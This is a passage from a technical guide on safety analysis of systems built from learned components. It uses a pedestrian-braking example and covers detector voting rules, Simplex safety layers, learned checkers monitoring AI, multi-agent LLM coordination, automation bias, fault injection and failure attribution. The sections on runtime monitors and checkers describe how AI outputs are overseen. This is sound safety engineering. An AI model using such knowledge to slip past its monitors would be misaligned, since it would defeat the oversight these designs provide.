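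To choose among the rules, the carmaker needs to know how often each situation occurs and how much harm each error does. Switching from two-of-three to any-one lowers the miss rate by 0.118 percentage points and raises the false alarm rate by 2.94 points, 25 times as much. Suppose the car meets 1,000 confusing situations in which its path is clear for every pedestrian in its path. The any-one rule then does less harm overall than two-of-three only if a miss is more than 25,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. Waiting for all three detectors would be best only if a miss were less than about five times as harmful as a needless stop.

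The cautious choice can therefore be unsafe. On an empty road, a needless stop delays the car by only a few seconds, so the any-one rule makes sense. With a lorry ten metres behind, hard braking can injure the people in the car. Frequent false alarms may also lead drivers to switch the system off. The carmaker could make the rule depend on the traffic behind, but the system would then need a rear-facing detector, and each vehicle that this detector missed would make hard braking look harmless. Some decisions have no cautious option, such as when one component's output is to steer left round an obstacle and another's is to steer right.

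These figures all assume that the detectors err independently. If they don't, the any-one rule loses most of its advantage. For example, if another 1 in 1,000 pedestrians is invisible to all three detectors, the rule's miss rate rises from 0.0008% to about 0.1%, while its false alarms stay the same.

A fixed rule is the one part of the system that engineers can check completely. Three detectors that each report "object" or "no object" give eight combinations. Adding a third possible report, "unable to see", gives 27, which is few enough to check by hand. This check would reveal a weakness in the two-of-three rule. If a low sun blinds the camera and the rule counts the camera detector's empty list as a vote against braking, the car brakes only if the lidar and radar detectors both report the person. The miss rate rises to 3.96%, which is higher than that of either detector alone. If the rule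 instead excludes the camera and the car brakes when either of the other detectors reports an object, it misses 0.04% of pedestrians and has false alarms in 1.99% of clear situations.

### Priorities, averages and learned fusion

A fixed priority settles conflicts immediately, which is useful when two systems can command the same brakes. In detection, though, it ignores evidence from the lower-priority detectors. If the lidar detector always overrules the others, the car misses 2% of pedestrians, just as it would with no camera or radar.

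Averaging suits measurements such as distance. Suppose the lidar detector's distance errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the camera detector's have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The best weights are 80% for lidar and 20% for the camera, which give an average with a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, slightly better than lidar alone. If the camera's errors grow to 3 metres at night and the weights stay the same, the average has a standard deviation of 0.72 metres, which is worse than lidar alone. Averaging can also wrongly combine detections of different objects. If one detector reports a person on the left kerb and the other reports a different person on the right kerb, the average position is in the middle of the road.

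A fusion model trained on recordings could learn to give the camera less weight at night, but it can only learn from failures that the recordings contain. If the camera never got dirty while the engineers were collecting data, the model may keep relying on a dirty camera. The model also adapts to particular versions of the detectors, as the path predictor did to the half-metre error, so the carmaker has to test it again whenever a supplier retrains a detector.

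### Which votes to check

Designers can add a verifier that checks some of the votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when this helps a group of nine agents that each vote yes or no. Each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure, such as a faulty document that all the agents have read, raises each agent's error rate to 80%. The verifier errs 2% of the time.

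On these assumptions, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases if nobody checks it. Checking the close votes reduces this to 7.93%, while checking the same share of votes at random reduces it to 9.06%. But if agents err 90% of the time during a shared failure, checking close votes leaves 9.98% of cases wrong, more than the 9.41% left by random checks.

Badly misled agents agree with one another, so in this second case a unanimous vote is wrong 24% of the time. A five-to-four vote is wrong 21% of the time and a six-to-three vote only 4%, so unanimous and five-to-four votes both deserve a check more than six-to-three votes. Choosing the votes where a check should remove the most error lowers the error rate to 6.73%. To choose them, designers need to know how often shared failures occur and how strong they are, which requires counts of joint failures. Krishnamaneni's results come from a mathematical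 model, so they show what can happen but not how often real agents behave this way.

### The Simplex arrangement

Voting treats components as equals, but the Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, gives them different roles. A complex controller that engineers cannot verify runs the system most of the time. When the system gets close to an unsafe state, a monitor switches control to a simple controller that they can verify. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the simple controller, so it still holds when engineers change the complex controller.

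Sha and others later applied the idea to perception in a design called Perception Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this design. Perception Simplex's safety layer finds obstacles in lidar data with an ordinary geometric algorithm. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

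This condition sets a maximum safe speed for the car. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the safety layer is certain to detect an object half a metre tall from 30 metres away. With a total delay of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at about 66 km/h can stop within that distance. An object 30 centimetres tall is certain to be detected only from 10 metres away, which lowers the safe speed to 33 km/h.

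If the learned layer drives towards an obstacle it has failed to detect, the safety layer stops the car. The geometric algorithm does not work out which lane the obstacle is in, so the car also stops for objects it would have passed safely.

### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues try to reduce these needless stops by having the safety layer request a new plan before it brakes. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of a missed obstacle. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. This exchange cannot make the car less safe as long as the check never passes an unsafe action and a safe fallback is always available.

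The safety layer also receives the learned layer's estimate of the lane boundaries, although designers of safety layers normally forbid information from flowing in this direction. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores irrelevant obstacles.

Bansal and colleagues decide which learned outputs the safety layer may use by drawing the software as a graph in which faults can travel along the arrows. They forbid any output that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because a fault in it could disable both the detector and the safety layer. They also exclude outputs that depend on the detector, since these would create a loop that their model does not cover. They consider lane detection acceptable because no path connects it to the detector in either direction.

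If only the obstacle detector fails, the protection is the same as in Perception Simplex, but it differs if lane detection also fails. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault directly causes a system failure, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault causes one if no safety layer stops it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault spreads to the safety layer. The table gives the probability of a system failure when both faults are present, with invented values in the last column.

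| Design | Probability of system failure | If f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee, arguing that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, much as it needs working brakes. But a low sun that hides a pedestrian could easily hide the lane markings too, whereas it does not usually disable the brakes. In their test system, one end-to-end model produces both outputs from the same sensor data. Their condition only prevents one output from feeding the other, so a common cause could still make both wrong. An analyst would have to measure how often the two fail together.

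They also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. The guarantee also covers obstacles that move away from the car, but not a person who walks into its path, so it would exclude many of the pedestrians in the braking example.

The researchers simulated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. They tested each design in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each of two obstacle positions.

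| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex stopped for the obstacle in the next lane in nine runs out of ten. The vehicle never hit that obstacle, so every stop for it was unnecessary. The simulated road had no other traffic, so the tests could not show how those stops would have affected a following lorry.

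The end-to-end model could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so the researchers tested that link separately in nuPlan. There the car got past the missed obstacle in 29 of 39 runs (74%), because it sometimes began changing lanes before reaching the braking zone. The researchers did not test both links in one system. The CARLA tests used clear daylight and assumed correct lane detection, which leaves out the situation in which the new link adds risk.

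### When the checker is learned too

Perception Simplex can work without machine learning because it only has to establish that something solid is in the way. Many checks have to establish more than that. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted and check them from outside while the system runs. They accept that the checker may need AI too, since perception is difficult without it. They think that when AI provides most of a system's function, checking it will probably take more AI.

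A verified checker catches every error within its proven range, whatever the cause, while a learned checker catches only some errors, and its training affects which ones. If it was trained on images similar to the detector's, both may miss the same pedestrians, as two detectors can, even if the checker does well in its own tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want AI-based checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating this takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, the carmaker would need about 300 misses by the detector, all caught by the checker, to claim that the checker overlooks less than 1% of them. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians produces 300 misses in about 15,000 pedestrians, and the carmaker would have to collect new misses after retraining it. The requirements for difference and reliability can also conflict, because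 a less accurate checker may share fewer of the detector's errors.

Ordinary software can still do part of the checking, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out for some AI-generated solutions. In the braking example, a short program can verify that a planned path avoids every object on the list, but not that the list is complete. The carmaker might need a learned checker for that. Bloomfield and Rushby's position paper contains no measurements and leaves open how different a checker has to be.

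### Groups of language-model agents

Designers of agent groups must also decide whether to check the agents' work before combining it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and programming. The study tested 260 configurations, with models released up to 2025, and gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget.

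In independent groups, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In centralised groups, a coordinating agent assigns the work and cross-checks the results. Agents in decentralised groups debate until they reach a consensus, and hybrid groups combine a coordinator with direct messages between agents. The third column below follows from the success rates.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Published error amplification |
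|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues define the measure behind the 17.2 figure as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, and they estimated it from the text in the agents' records. It does not mean that independent groups give 17 times as many wrong answers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound that confirms this. If each of n agents handles one part of a task with error probability p, and any error spoils the result, the group fails at most n times as often as one agent. The groups in the main comparison had no more than four agents, so the ratio of failure rates could not have exceeded four.

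Joining answers without comparing them lowered the success rate. Adding a coordinator reversed most of that drop, but on average did no better than one agent working alone. The experiment does not show that a coordinator is better than a vote, because the independent groups did not vote.

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate questions, centralised groups succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, centralised groups succeeded 28.2% of the time and single agents 56.8%. The coordinator reduced one common error, leaving out facts established earlier, to 8.3%, compared with 24.1% in independent groups. It also introduced misunderstandings between agents, at a rate of 1.8%, compared with 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid groups.

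A coordinator also has to act on the errors it finds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs. Detection was more frequent in the Magentic-One system, at 41%, because its coordinator keeps a record that flags repeated loops. However, detecting errors did not lead to effective responses. Errors typically passed through five recorded steps before a symptom appeared, so checking only the final answer would often catch them late. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) instead proposes screening the messages between agents, which can stop an error earlier without retraining the agents.

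### A person who decides

Designers often give a person the final decision, hoping that person will catch what the machines miss. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms, following a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues that focused on clinical decision aids. A radiologist makes an error of omission by passing over a tumour because neither program outlined it, and an error of commission by ordering a biopsy of a harmless spot because a program did outline it.

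Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which covered health care among other fields. It found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a program can therefore make the person checking it less likely to catch its errors. Suppose a program errs on 10% of scans and the radiologist catches half of the errors, so 5% of the readings are wrong. If a new version errs on only 5% of scans but the radiologist comes to trust it and catches only one error in ten, 4.5% of the readings are still wrong.

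In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military target-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who first identified a target themselves and then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 comparable members of the public. Their training may explain this, but the experiment could not isolate its effect, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

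Other soldiers trusted the machine too little. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting aid. The participants showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published what appears to be an account of the same research by one of the researchers, who reports that the gap between trust in the machine and trust in human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researcher also warns against relying on a single study.

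Distrust of a system's output may prevent a wrongful strike, but it can also cause one. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

In these experiments the advice came from one source at a time, a machine or a human, so they reveal little about what people do when two programs disagree. Interpreting two programs' outputs is hard even when the accuracy of each is known. Suppose that 2% of scans show cancer, and that each of the radiologist's two programs flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy scans. If their errors are independent and both flag a scan, the probability of cancer is 62%. If only one flags it, the two results cancel out and the probability stays at 2%. But if the programs always make the same errors, the second flag adds no information,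 and the probability after two flags is only 16%. The radiologist therefore cannot interpret two flags without knowing how often the programs err together.

Agreement can mislead even more when one output depends on another. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) imagine a system that advises a leader on whether to use military force. Two sets of models contribute to a threat analysis, which goes both to the leader and to a third set of models that recommends a strategy. If the analysis is wrong, the leader may receive a false warning together with a plan that seems to confirm it. They also point out that data may reach the system with different delays, so a recommendation can mix information from different moments. Two models may then disagree because they describe different moments, even if both are correct.

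A display could help by showing the age of each output and which outputs depend on others. The hospital could also ask the radiologist to record a reading before the programs' results appear, as the cadets did with their first identification. This takes longer, but it gives the hospital one opinion that the programs have not influenced and lets it later count how often the radiologist abandoned a correct reading for a wrong one.

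## Testing the assembled system, and testing it again after a change

Engineers have to run the components together to find out how the assembled car will drive. Good test results for every component and a checked combining rule don't show this, because a later component may make an earlier one's error harmless, and a hazard can arise even when no component makes an error.

It makes sense to test the whole system unaltered first, in varied situations, to provide a baseline for the later tests. Engineers then deliberately corrupt one component's output, corrupt two components' outputs at once, and use output substitution to work out which components mattered.

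### Whole-system runs in varied situations

Suppose the carmaker varies six conditions in a simulator. It uses four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and three kinds of pedestrian (walking, pushing a bicycle or using a wheelchair). The pedestrian may be partly hidden or in full view, the car may be slow or fast, and a lorry may or may not be behind it. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 situations.

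Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values, such as night and a wheelchair user, occur together in at least one run. Twelve well-chosen runs achieve this, and fewer cannot because light and weather alone have twelve combinations. Software testers call such a set of runs a covering array. Finding the smallest one is very hard for large problems, according to the literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), but a slightly larger array is usually good enough.

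*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that interactions among a few factors cause nearly all software failures, which is the argument for testing pairs. That may not hold for a learned detector, which can fail because of something nobody listed as a factor, such as the pattern on a coat. A pairwise set can also miss a failure that requires low sun, a bicycle and a lorry together. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that engineers typically add random tests for this reason. Twelve runs are also far too few to estimate a failure rate.

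When a run ends in a crash, several components have often made errors. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried two existing search tools on Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The researchers could not trace 47 of the first tool's 98 collisions, or 190 of the second's 265, to a single module, typically because several had erred. A test report that attributed each crash to one module would therefore be misleading for about half of the first tool's collisions and 72% of the second's.

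### Corrupting one output

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt what a component receives or what it sends. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides software that imitates faults in camera, lidar and radar data, including a broken lens, a dirty window and a misaligned mounting. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests on real computing hardware, with delayed sensor data and flipped bits in the processors. Tests like these show how a detector reacts to a fault, but if the detector's output stays correct, no error reaches the rest of the system.

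Corrupting the detector's output tests how the rest of the system handles a detector error, whatever its cause. The corrupted output should resemble mistakes that the detector really makes, which the interface record lists. Injecting faults at random times can waste many runs, because an empty camera list does no harm on an empty road. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) used the results of an STPA analysis to decide where and when to inject faults. In the braking example, the engineers could limit the test to blanking the camera's list when a person is in the car's path.

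Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, corrupted the information passing from perception to control while a simulated car crossed a junction without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 simulations without corruption and 9,661 with it. Missing objects, blind regions, phantom objects, late data and positions that drifted in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Positions that drifted in a straight line significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle without significantly raising the odds of a collision, so a test that counted only crashes would have missed the loss of safety margin. The study simulated only one kind of junction, and straight-line drift may cause crashes elsewhere.

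Wang and colleagues took 100 situations that Pylot normally handled, added random errors to one module's output and counted how often the system then failed. They did this three times for each size of error. The table shows the average failure rates.

| Corrupted output | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or position of detected objects | 3% (error of up to 10%) | 4% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
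| Predicted paths | 1% (0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planned path of the car | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

The paper gives 6% for medium perception errors, but the three repetitions average 4%. An error of half a metre caused failure in 31% of cases when it was in the planned path and in 17% when it was in the predicted paths, perhaps because fewer steps remain after planning to reduce its effect. The low failure rates for small errors are less reassuring than they look, because random errors in successive outputs can partly cancel, whereas a detector that always places objects half a metre too far away makes the same error every time.

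Engineers should repeat each run that has an injected fault without the fault. Otherwise they may blame the fault for a crash that would have happened anyway. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds this weakness in earlier work.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found driving software robust to single random faults, partly because later steps compensated for them. When an injected fault made the car speed up, for instance, the software braked. The study tested two driving systems, and DriveAV withstood the removal of obstacles from its data better than Apollo did, partly because DriveAV had an extra component that detected free space. A system can therefore pass every single-fault test because another component compensates for the fault, even though that component may also fail.

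### Corrupting two outputs at once

Suppose the car in the braking example brakes if any one detector reports a person, and each detector independently misses 2% of pedestrians. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the car fails to brake for 0.08 on average. If the engineers silence only the camera detector or only the lidar detector, the average rises to 4. If they silence both, it rises to 200, because only the radar detector is left.

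The interaction between two alterations is the change they cause together minus the changes they cause separately:

interaction = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Here it is about 192 missed pedestrians per 10,000, so nearly all of the danger comes from losing both detectors. This figure doesn't show how likely that is, so the engineers should start with pairs that have a reason to fail together, such as two detectors whose training data was labelled by the same company. The sensor-fault software described above also includes combined faults, such as a faulty lidar scanner in fog.

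The number of tests grows quickly. If there are n outputs and k ways to alter each, there are nk single alterations, k² · n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and (k + 1)ⁿ combinations in all, counting the unaltered system. The braking example has four learned outputs. Suppose the engineers can correct each one, silence it, delay it or shift its positions:

| Learned outputs | Single alterations | Pairs | All combinations |
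|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 96 | 625 |
| 30 | 120 | 6,960 | About 9 × 10²⁰ |

In the braking example, testing the unaltered system, the single alterations and the pairs takes 113 runs per situation, or 1,356 runs for the twelve situations chosen earlier. Testing all 625 combinations in all 288 situations would take 180,000 runs.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs further by altering several outputs in the same run. A covering array of 25 runs includes every pair of settings for the four outputs, and a few dozen runs are enough for 30 outputs. But some alterations hide others. For example, if the engineers replace the predicted path, the rule no longer receives the errors that the detectors caused in the original path. When a run fails, the engineers also have to undo the alterations one by one to find out which ones caused the failure. Testing each pair separately is therefore better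 unless the system is large.

### Output substitution, step by step

Output substitution uses corrected outputs as well as corrupted ones, as the captioning study did. The procedure is:

1. Choose a set of runs and a measure of the result, such as the number of pedestrians for whom the car fails to brake.
2. Rerun the unaltered system and check that it behaves as it did originally.
3. Replace one component's output with a corrected or corrupted one, rerun everything that depends on it, and record the change in the result.
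4. Restore that output and repeat step 3 for every other component.
5. Repeat for pairs, and calculate the interaction for each.

Suppose the car brakes only if two of the three detectors report an object, and all three miss a pedestrian. Correcting only the camera detector's output doesn't make the car brake, because there is still only one report. The same is true of lidar and radar, so an engineer who stopped after step 4 would conclude that none of the detectors mattered, even though correcting any two makes the car brake.

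Correcting two components together is less informative when one feeds the other. Replacing the predictor's output with the true path already removes any errors it inherited from the detectors, so correcting a detector as well can affect only what the rule receives directly from that detector.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a test environment for AI agents at 24 points and continued from each. The environment's tools failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. They restarted the random number generator from the same seed but had not saved how far it had advanced, so the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. Once they saved the generator's position as well, all the runs matched.

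Engineers need to compare the rerun with the original run, including its intermediate outputs. Comparing only reruns with one another would have missed the problem, because five restored copies agreed in all 24 cases, and so would comparing final scores, which never changed. If a component cannot repeat its outputs exactly, as can happen with a language model that another company hosts, engineers have to run both versions many times and compare the averages.

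Engineers also have to decide when to begin the substitution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that correcting an agent's record of past events does not undo what the error has already done to its surroundings. Similarly, if engineers correct a pedestrian's label one second before a crash, they find out whether the car could still have stopped. To find out whether the wrong label caused the crash, they must correct it from the start.

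### Finding the responsible component after a failure

Wang and colleagues identify the module responsible for a crash by judging each module on the input it received. If the detector places a person one metre too far left, they shift the true path by the same metre before comparing it with the predicted one, so that the detector's error is not counted against the predictor. They used this test to search for collisions in which only one chosen module had erred, and found 216.7 on average, compared with 79.0 for the best existing tool. This helps developers decide which module to repair, but the search excludes collisions in which several modules erred, which matter most to an analyst looking for dangerous combinations.

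When language-model agents fail, engineers rarely know the correct output of each step, so researchers have tested whether other models can find the mistake by reading the record of the run. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passed between steps, selects up to four suspect steps, and has a language model judge which correction would have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on a language model's internal signals as it processes the record. The table compares both methods with a random guess and with asking GPT-4o directly.

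| Method | Hand-designed agent system: agent | Hand-designed agent system: step | Automatically designed systems: agent | Automatically designed systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole record | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | – | 33.3% | – | 45.4% |

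The best methods of 2026 find the decisive step in a third to a half of the failures. Only 58 of the runs come from the hand-designed system, so Jin and colleagues' lead there is less than one run. Newer language models also often miss the decisive step. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 identified the right step 45% of the time on another set of failed runs, and repeated tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave 45% to 50%.

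Results are much better on artificial failures. For *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed successful runs and injected one error into each, producing 12,326 failures with a known cause. Jin and colleagues found the injected step in 91.4% of their test cases, but only after training on other runs from the same benchmark, so their method may have learned to recognize injected errors. Without that training, GPT-5.6 Luna found the step in 63.6%.

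Models often mistake a later symptom for the cause of a failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 identified the right agent every time but the right step in only 51% to 59% of cases, depending on the prompt. With the better prompt, 87 of its 128 wrong answers were steps that came after the error. The task is harder when there are several faults at once. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 identified one faulty agent in 84.2% of cases but the complete set in only 16.5%. The best method identified the complete set in 46.8% of cases.

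Assigning responsibility for a failure is difficult partly because people define responsibility differently. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a checker that was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and did not, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Under the Who&When definition, the earlier mistake would be the decisive one. Even under a single definition, the experts who worked with Chen and colleagues initially had agreement scores of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. To address this ambiguity, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for more than one expert view of a failure.

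In safety analysis, an automatic verdict on which component caused a failure is best used as a list of components to test by output substitution. Engineers can then record every correction that would have prevented the failure, without having to agree on a single cause.

### How a better detector can make the chain worse

Suppose the camera supplier in the braking example delivers a new model. It labels 96% of pedestrians correctly, up from 95%, and misses none, whereas the old model missed 2%. When the old model mislabeled a pedestrian, it usually chose "cyclist", and the predictor still got the path right half the time. The new model labels the remaining 4% as signposts. The predictor treats signposts as stationary, so it gets 95% of these pedestrians' paths wrong.

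| Camera detector's output | Old model: pedestrians | Old model: wrong paths | New model: pedestrians | New model: wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 950 | 38 | 960 | 38.4 |
| Wrong label | 30 | 15 | 40 | 38 |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 73 | 1,000 | 76.4 |

The chain's error rate rises from 7.3% to 7.6%, although the detector has improved by both of its own measures. The rate would have fallen to 5.8% if the predictor had still got half of the wrongly labelled cases right. The update makes the chain worse whenever the new labels mislead the predictor more than 86.5% of the time.

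An increase this small is hard to detect by measuring the whole chain. If the engineers test each version on different pedestrians, they need about 94,000 pedestrians per version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running both versions on the same recordings requires far fewer, about 13,000 if 11.5 paths per 1,000 change from right to wrong and 8.1 change from wrong to right.

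Looking at the new kind of error is quicker still. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, the predictor would fail on about 38 of the 40 that were mislabelled. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate on mislabelled pedestrians would be about 83% to 99%. This rules out the old rate of 50% and gives the engineers good reason to delay the update, though it doesn't prove that the chain has got worse.

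### Research on backward compatibility

An update is backward compatible if whatever relied on the old version still works with the new one. Srivastava and colleagues (2020) examined this in machine learning systems that keep changing, in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. Later work often counts negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old model got right. If the old camera model labelled 950 pedestrians correctly and the new one mislabels 19 of them, the rate is 2%.

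*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several ways to reduce negative flips. Developers can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, though it then also learns the old model's mistakes. They can combine several models, or set a limit on the flip rate during training. They can also keep the old model running and choose between the two predictions case by case, which takes more computing time. Another remedy protects categories the model already knows but may leave it worse at newly added ones, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

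Recent studies also examine pipelines in which only one component changes. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures what happens to individual queries when developers replace the search component that finds documents for a language model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines six families of language models that judge whether documents answer a query. Newer versions lost some abilities even when their overall scores improved. Nearly every family lost far more with one prompt than with another, so the harm from an update also depends on parts of the pipeline that stay the same, such as the prompt.

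A new component with a low flip rate can still make the system worse. Suppose the new camera model correctly labels all 950 pedestrians whom the old model labelled correctly, plus ten others, so it has no negative flips. Among the 50 pedestrians whom the old model mislabelled or missed, the number of wrong predicted paths still rises from 35 to about 38, because the new model's errors cause wrong predictions more often. The carmaker should therefore count flips in the braking decision as well as in the labels.

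### What to retest

These cases suggest that after a change, testers should repeat every measurement whose result could depend on what changed. The influence map shows which measurements these are. They include tests of the components that receive the changed component's output and counts of its joint failures with the components that work alongside it.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New camera detector | Its own tests, the predictor's error rate after each kind of output, joint misses with lidar and radar, and every alteration test that involves the camera |
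| New path predictor | Its error rate after each kind of detector output, the timing of the whole chain, and every alteration test that involves the predictor |
| New labelling company or base model for several components | The tests for each component that uses it, and their joint failures |
| New combining rule | Whole-system runs and all the alteration tests, but not the detectors' own tests |
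| New consumer of an output, such as the headlamp control | Whole-system runs with the new function switched on |

For the camera detector, four single alterations and 48 pairs involve the changed output. Testing these and the unaltered system in twelve situations takes 636 runs, less than half of the original 1,356. If the update changes how the predictor or the rule responds to other errors, the engineers have to repeat the remaining runs too. They should also add new situations, because a supplier that has received the old test recordings may have trained on them.

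The carmaker needs to decide in advance what would block an update. It should hold an update if the whole system exceeds its error limit in any important situation, or if the new version makes a kind of error that is missing from the interface record. This rule is better than forbidding every negative flip in the braking decision, which would block nearly all updates, including those that prevent many more accidents than they cause. If the new version makes an unrecorded kind of error, the engineers can feed that error to every component that uses its output before deciding. They also have to review each flip from braking to not braking for a person, because they have no general signal for predicting which cases will get worse.

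### What to log in service

Chen and colleagues measured how much complete logs help in tracing a failure. With complete records of 220 failed runs, their standard method found the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. When the method could also rerun the system to test possible causes, it found the decisive step in 33% of cases. Many logs contain only outputs, but an engineer investigating a wrong path also needs the predictor's inputs.

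For each braking decision, the car in the example should log:

- the version of every component and of the rule;
- each component's input and output, with the time at which the sensor took the measurement and the time at which the message arrived;
- the probabilities of all labels, not just the most likely one, and the state of the novelty alarm;
- the rule's decision and the reports on which it was based;
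- any stored values, such as earlier positions, and the state of any random number generator;
- what the driver did.

Raw sensor data take up too much space to keep for every journey, so the car might hold the last 30 seconds in memory and save them when a trigger occurs. Disagreement between the detectors is a better trigger than hard braking, because if the lidar detector reports a person and the camera detector does not, the camera detector may have missed someone. Disagreement will not reveal a pedestrian whom all three detectors miss, so the car should also save recordings when the driver brakes or swerves and the system does nothing, and at random moments of ordinary driving. People can then check these recordings for anyone the detectors overlooked.

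## Judging whether the analysis can be relied on

The finished analysis goes to an assessor, who may work for a regulator, an insurer or a separate department of the carmaker. Assessors can seldom repeat the tests. They need the reasoning in writing to judge whether the results support the conclusion that the system is safe enough.

### An assurance case for the braking example

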